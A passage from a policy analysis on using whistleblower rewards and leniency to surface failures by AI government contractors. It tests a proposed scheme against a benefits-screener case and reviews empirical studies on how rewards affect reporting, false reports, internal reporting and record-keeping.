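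5. If the contractor misses the deadline or lies, an employee with a receipt can take the evidence to the inspector general and qualify for a share of any penalty or recovery.

An agency could adopt some of this by contract, including the promise about performance ratings. It cannot promise immunity from the False Claims Act, because the Justice Department and private relators could still sue. Congress would have to limit the use of timely reports in those suits. Congress should also provide that publishing a report never disqualifies the person who made it from a later reward.

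The receipt is meant to stop engineers from seeking a larger payment by staying silent until the contractor misses its deadline. An engineer could still try to cause a delay by sending the warning to a mailbox that nobody reads. The contract should therefore name the person who must receive internal reports, and the reward should depend on the engineer having told that person or the outside office in time.

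### Testing the division on the benefits case

Suppose the benefits engineer finishes the sample on a Monday, just before the tenth invoice. The engineer emails the named contact and gets a receipt from the outside office. The first notice is due on Thursday. Under the price schedule used earlier, a 9 percent error rate costs the contractor $250,000 a month.

| What happened | Contractor | Engineer |
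|---|---|---|
| Accuracy fell recently for innocent reasons, and the contractor reports it by Thursday | Accepts the price cut until it fixes the screener; no penalty | Protected; perhaps a small fixed award |
| The original test was honest but poor, and the contractor reports it by Thursday | Also repays up to $2.25 million for the first nine invoices; no penalty | Protected, but no award if the engineer ran the test |
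| Managers ignore the email and keep sending full invoices | Penalties, and triple the loss if a court finds fraud | Can earn a share |
| Managers knew from the start that the rate was 9 percent | No leniency, even if the contractor reports by Thursday | Can earn a share |

The second row is the most difficult case. The contractor has not lied to anyone, but it owes $2.25 million as soon as it admits the mistake. A promise not to blame the company would not reduce that bill, which could ruin a small firm. The agency could let the contractor pay in instalments or do some of the rechecking of old claims in place of payment. It should not cancel the debt, because bidders would then have less reason to test their systems properly before certifying them.

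In the third row, the contractor could avoid $3.75 million in price cuts by hiding the fault until the contract ends, but would risk the $11.25 million judgment calculated earlier. Hiding the fault therefore pays only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. If an engineer can earn part of the $11.25 million by reporting the fault, the contractor is much more likely to be caught, and so has a reason to accept leniency while it is still available.

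The fourth row depends on finding the old test file. If managers have deleted it, the contractor may be mistaken for an honest company with a poor test and treated as in the second row. Someone who kept a lawful copy, or who remembers the meeting where the figure was changed, could still expose the lie, so the programme should be able to withdraw leniency if such evidence appears later.

The division does not determine what happens to the claimants. In aviation, removing all identifying details from a report rarely harms anyone, because most reported events are near misses. In this case, people have already lost benefits and need to know that the screener made a mistake so that they can appeal. In all four rows, the agency should recheck the denied claims and write to the people affected, even if its letter reveals which contractor failed.

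## Whether rewards produce useful reports

Paying whistleblowers makes sense only if it brings in reports that are worth investigating and would not otherwise be made. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI failures. The existing evidence comes mostly from research on fraud, along with some laboratory experiments and a field experiment on absent school staff, and much of it applies poorly to AI contractors.

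### Famous cases and interviews

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit, and used interviews and news reports to work out each person's motives. Most of the whistleblowers had moral motives, far fewer had financial ones, and at least 33 percent seemed to bear a grudge. More than half suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent.

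Financial motives were rarer partly because only four of the 30 used a formal procedure that could have paid them. One of the four filed a retaliation complaint, which offers compensation, not a reward.

Even a much larger sample of people who reported could not show what effect rewards have. Suppose 100 engineers discover that their employers have lied to an agency. Ten report it for moral reasons and 90 stay silent, but 20 of those 90 would have reported it for $1 million. A study of the ten who reported would find that they all had moral motives and might conclude that money hardly matters, even though the reward would have tripled the number of reports.

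The sample's bias towards famous, successful cases adds to the problem. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but found too little to publish.

For *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 relators they identified in 17 cases that drug manufacturers settled between 2001 and 2009. After tax and legal fees, the relators had received between $100,000 and $42 million, with a median of $3 million.

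All 26 whistleblowers said that the reward had not motivated them to join the suit. Eleven cited integrity, seven cited public safety and seven cited justice, while five feared taking the blame themselves. Only six had set out to bring a qui tam suit. Many of the others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work.

Kesselheim and colleagues note a possible bias, which is that people who have won millions may not like to say they did it for the money. The reward may also have mattered even if it didn't motivate them, because lawyers often take these cases for a share of it. Without the prospect of that share, a relator with purely moral motives might never have found a lawyer willing to work for five years.

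The interviews are better evidence of how a case harms the relator. Eighteen of the 22 company insiders said their employers had pressured them, and 13 of the 26 relators reported stress-related health problems. The cases took 4.9 years on average. Afterwards, only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry. Most relators thought the money had not been worth the trouble, though 22 of the 26 believed they had done something important. All 26 had won their cases, so relators who lose probably fare worse.

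### Comparing larger and smaller rewards

To estimate the effect of a reward, researchers need to compare similar people who face different rewards. Dyck, Morse and Zingales made an early attempt in 2010, using 216 corporate fraud cases from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, more than any other group, while auditors exposed 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, where employees can often sue under the False Claims Act, they exposed 41 percent, against 14 percent in other industries. The gap is consistent with rewards having a large effect, but health care differs from other industries in many ways. For example, a nurse or a clerk may spot fraudulent bills more easily than a factory worker spots false accounts.

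*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) makes a better comparison, using 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three federal appeals courts had issued rulings, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, that made these suits more profitable in their own regions. One ruling let relators claim more than the amount in their original complaint. The paper compares changes in the affected districts with changes elsewhere over the same period.

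The number of suits rose by 6.9 percent in the affected districts. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case. The share of cases it joined rose by about 3 percentage points, as did the share that ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted hopeless cases, both shares should have fallen.

This is probably the best evidence that rewards bring useful reports about government contractors, but the effect is small. The average district received about three suits a year, so a 6.9 percent rise means roughly one more suit per district every five years. The rulings increased an existing reward, so the study cannot show the effect of introducing one where none exists, which could be much greater. Only three of the 12 regions had such a ruling, so an unrelated change in one of them could have influenced the result.

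Researchers studying the securities programme have mostly examined whether it deters misconduct. Dey and colleagues cite work by Berger and Lee and by Wiedman and Zhu, who found less misreporting in company accounts after the programme began. Congress created the programme as part of a large package of financial reforms, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Less misreporting also doesn't show that the tips were good, since managers may behave better merely because they fear being reported. Dey and colleagues also cite Call and colleagues, who found higher penalties and longer prison sentences in cases that involved whistleblowers, but serious frauds may attract more whistleblowers.

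### Laboratory experiments

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a reward. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, gave participants the chance to report misconduct to an authority that could punish it. Rewards made reporting more likely, but so did fines for staying silent and a simple command to report. The command costs nothing, so an agency could try it first by stating in each AI contract that staff should report incidents.

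Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2018), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, also found that rewards increased reporting. They examined how much people cared about public approval, and recommended shielding whistleblowers from public scrutiny when the harm from the misconduct is hard for outsiders to see. Many AI failures cause harm of this kind. If an error rate rises from 3 to 9 percent, for example, the public may not notice the harm and may see only an employee who took money to embarrass an employer.

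Beri and Baker cite a paper by Niklas Wallmeier as a review of the experimental evidence on rewards. The published version, *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025), mainly reports an experiment on protection but also summarises earlier work on rewards. That summary is fairly favourable to rewards, though it includes one experiment in which rewards reduced reporting.

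Participants in laboratory experiments are often students, who risk a few euros rather than a career. Fischer and Gollwitzer's *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (2023) reviews methods for studying whistleblowing and describes valid ones as difficult to design. The experiments can suggest whether a reward tends to help, but not how large it must be for an AI engineer to report an incident.

### False and weak reports

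In their survey of the field, *Whistleblowing*, Bigus and Momsen (2023) conclude that in economic theory rewards give people stronger reasons to expose misconduct but can have unwanted side effects. The side effect critics mention most often is a large number of bad reports.

Wallmeier and Promann's experiment shows how this could happen. Under different sets of rules, 147 students repeatedly played a game in which a manager could steal from a third party and an employee could report the manager. With no protection, employees were willing to report a real theft 72 percent of the time and to make a false report 13 percent of the time. When they could report anonymously and a report also guaranteed that the manager could not take their money, those figures rose to 89 and 54 percent. Employees had found that even a false report protected their money. Managers also stole in 8 percent of rounds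 instead of 41 percent.

In another experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider found that protecting people based only on their stated belief increased both true and false reports. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Stricter protection based on facts reduced the problem.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more reassuring. In Dey and colleagues' study, suits did not get weaker as rewards grew, perhaps because a relator needs a lawyer and has to describe the fraud in detail. Still, fewer than 30 percent of the suits settled, so many of them had little merit or too little evidence. Beri and Baker respond to the objection about false tips by arguing that their number matters less than how often they succeed. They are right about deterrence, but an office still has to pay people to read false tips.

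Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem for an AI programme than lies. Suppose 100 engineers work on systems with a true error rate of 3 percent, and each checks 50 decisions. About six would find an error rate of 8 percent or more by chance. If all six reported this, the office would spend about 800 hours on the 133-hour checks described earlier and find nothing wrong. It could avoid most of this work by asking for a larger sample before starting a full check. It could also protect anyone who reasonably believes there is a fault but pay only for faults it confirms, so that engineers' job security would not depend on confirmation.

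### Payment and moral motives

Rewards might also discourage people who would have reported without one. The best evidence comes from *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021), a field experiment with 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry. Interviewers phoned the employees and asked in confidence which colleagues had been absent from school. Fiorin randomly offered some employees a payment for each absent colleague they named. Separately, he told some that the government might punish the absentees and promised others that the government would never see their answers.

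| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues might be punished | 15 percent reported an absence | 10 percent |
| Answers would not reach the government | 6 percent | 12 percent |

Payment reduced reporting by about a third when colleagues might suffer, but almost doubled it when nobody could. Fiorin attributes the difference to people's dislike of taking money for harming a colleague. In a later survey, 58 percent of respondents approved of unpaid reporting, but 69 percent had reservations about paid reporting. Payment reduced reporting only in schools where most staff objected to it.

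Butler and colleagues found no substantial effect of this kind in their laboratory experiment. The two results may be compatible. Fiorin's participants were informing on people they worked with every day in small communities, about an offence that many may have thought forgivable. An engineer who reports executives for faking a test result may feel less uneasy about taking the money. The benefits engineer is somewhere in between, because a friend on the same small team could lose their job over a report about the 9 percent error rate.

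A programme can reduce the conflict by paying reporters to describe the fault rather than to name whoever caused it. It could also let them decline the payment or give it to charity. These precautions seem less necessary for large fraud rewards, which mainly compensate reporters for a lost career.

Fiorin's results also support combining small fixed payments with non-punitive reporting, since payment worked when reports could not hurt colleagues. But the group that reported most was unpaid and believed the government might act. People seem to want their reports to have some effect, so a non-punitive scheme should promise to fix the fault without punishing the person who made the mistake. Fiorin did not test that combination, because his "harmless" reports led to no action.

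### Internal reporting

So far, evidence from False Claims Act cases does not support the concern that rewards lead staff to bypass their employers. Eighteen of the 22 insiders whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. In Dey and colleagues' larger sample, 897 of 1,666 employees had done so. Larger rewards did not significantly change that proportion, and the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 1.5 percentage points.

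The companies' responses to internal reports may explain why the employees went to court. According to the employees' own complaints, the companies ignored about 60 percent of the reports, tried to cover up the problem in 10 percent of cases and opened an investigation in only 6 percent. The companies might describe their responses differently.

The comparison includes only people who eventually sued. If a company fixed a problem after an internal report, there was usually no suit, so the report isn't in the data. The data would also exclude an employee who, because of the reward, sent an anonymous tip instead of warning a manager. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe complaints that stayed inside companies.

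In theory, outside rewards could either increase or reduce internal reporting. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) presents a model in which internal reporting does not simply fall as the outside reward grows. A manager who knows that an engineer could earn $2 million by going to the government has a good reason to take the engineer's email seriously, and engineers are more willing to write to managers who listen. A very large reward could still tempt people to go to the government without reporting internally first.

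For AI contractors, this objection is strongest when the fault is unintentional and the team could fix it quickly. That is a good reason for the fixed payments suggested earlier to cover people who told the company first.

### Waiting for losses to grow

A relator's share depends on the government's loss, so a relator who waits while the loss grows could earn more. None of these studies measures whether people delay reporting to increase their share. At least 67 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but few of them could have expected to earn more by waiting.

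The benefits contract shows how strong the temptation to wait could be. Suppose the contractor has lied from the start and overcharges the agency by $250,000 a month. After nine invoices, triple the loss is $6.75 million, and a 20 percent share is worth $1.35 million. A tenth invoice would raise the share to $1.5 million. An engineer who cared only about money would wait for the tenth invoice if the chance of losing the reward that month was below 10 percent. The engineer could lose the reward if a colleague sued first or if the contractor confessed.

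After 20 invoices, the same engineer would wait only if the chance was below about 5 percent, because another $150,000 adds proportionately less to a $3 million reward. The temptation to wait is therefore greatest early on, when a prompt report would save the agency the most. The rule that only the first relator can sue strongly discourages waiting at a large drug company where hundreds of people know about a scheme, but it is a weaker deterrent if only two engineers have seen the test file.

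Congress could largely remove the temptation to delay reporting by excluding from the reward calculation any losses that arose more than, say, 30 days after the whistleblower had the evidence. The same exception for internal efforts would apply as in the fixed-payment scheme. The government could still recover the full loss from the contractor.

### Keeping fewer records

Very large rewards may lead managers to hide problems from the workers who could report them. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by accounting researchers Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan. A manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it to a regulator. With a moderate reward, the manager tells the worker, who usually fixes the defect. With a very large reward, the manager expects the worker to report the defect and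 so keeps quiet. Reports then fall and the defect remains.

Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* examines the earlier decision of how good a warning system to build. In the model, managers who have no reason to fear whistleblowing choose a system that detects defects perfectly, but those who do fear it may choose a worse one. If the benefits contractor feared whistleblowing, it might check 30 decisions a month instead of 1,000.

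Both results are theoretical, and nobody has shown that real companies respond this way to rewards. An AI contractor also needs accurate test results to improve its product, so avoiding tests would hurt its business. Even so, this may be the most serious of the objections for AI, because an AI contractor can often decide whether evidence of a fault will exist. A drug company that overcharges the government has to create invoices, but an AI contractor that never measures its system's error rate leaves its engineers with nothing to report.

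The best protection is to put the tests and logs in the contract, as the illustrative notice clause does, so that missing records are themselves a breach. The agency should also keep checking decisions itself. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* (2025) presents a model in which encouraging whistleblowers leads the enforcer to investigate less when no tip arrives, which can make auditors less careful as well. An agency would make the same mistake if it took silence from the contractor's engineers as proof that the screener worked.

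### How well the evidence fits AI contractors

The table separates the findings about fraud from those that may say something about honest failures.

| Evidence | What people reported | Value for a contractor that lied | Value for an honest AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker | Fraud, safety violations and other wrongdoing | Shows motives and risks, not the effect of rewards | The same, though few cases were honest failures |
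| Kesselheim and colleagues | Fraud only | Good on the personal cost of a long case | Low |
| Dyck, Morse and Zingales | Fraud only | Suggestive | Very low |
| Dey and colleagues | Fraud only | High, since the same law would apply | Very low |
| Studies of the securities programme | False accounting only | Moderate if the contractor misled investors | Very low |
| Fiorin | Absence from work | Low | Moderate, since payment did not depend on recovering money |
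| Laboratory experiments | Misconduct in a game | Shows the likely direction of an effect | Low |

Even in fraud cases, rewards may not make up for the income whistleblowers lose. Dey and colleagues estimated that whistleblowers' incomes fell by up to 8.6 percent, or about $6,500 a year, and that the average relator could expect a reward of about $140,000. They concluded that the reward seemed to offset the loss. But they estimated income from the typical income in each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost a salary and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. Most suits also pay nothing, so the average reward overstates what a typical relator receives.

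An AI engineer earning $200,000 would lose $17,200 a year from an 8.6 percent fall in pay. The 89 whistleblowers whose careers Dey and colleagues traced online took an average of 1.1 years to start their next job. A gap that long would cost the engineer $220,000, already more than the average expected reward. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need more than the usual 10 to 30 percent unless the penalties are large. They cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people who build benefits screeners receive such offers, so a percentage suited to a leading lab may be too generous for most contractors.

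The small size of the AI field adds to the risk. Five of the insiders in the drug company interviews said their old employers had blackballed them. One had been about to start as a national trainer at another company when a vice president had security escort them out. AI engineers have an advantage because banks, hospitals and retailers also employ them. But the danger is greatest for specialists such as testers of advanced models, who may have only a handful of possible employers.

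Working out who or what is responsible is harder in AI cases than in most of the fraud cases. A sales representative told by a manager to break the law knows who gave the order, but the benefits engineer may not know what caused the errors. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied knew the general nature and scope of what had happened. Studies of people who understood the wrongdoing this well probably overstate how readily someone with a puzzling test result would come forward.

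In the drug company interviews, 16 of the 22 insiders noticed the fraud after joining a new company or moving to a new position. Newcomers may see problems that their colleagues have learned to ignore, so a contractor should explain the reporting scheme when people start work on a system and again when they change roles.

The effect of rewards is most uncertain for reports that recover no money. An agency could run a trial that protected whistleblowers on every contract but offered fixed payments on only some, chosen at random. If 10 percent of the contracts without payments produced a valid report in a year, and payments doubled that to 20 percent, the agency would need about 200 contracts in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It should also record how long people waited to report, whether they told their employer first and how many tests each contractor ran.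 A trial of this size could not detect an effect as small as the 6.9 percent rise in False Claims Act suits, but an effect that small might not justify the cost of a new programme.
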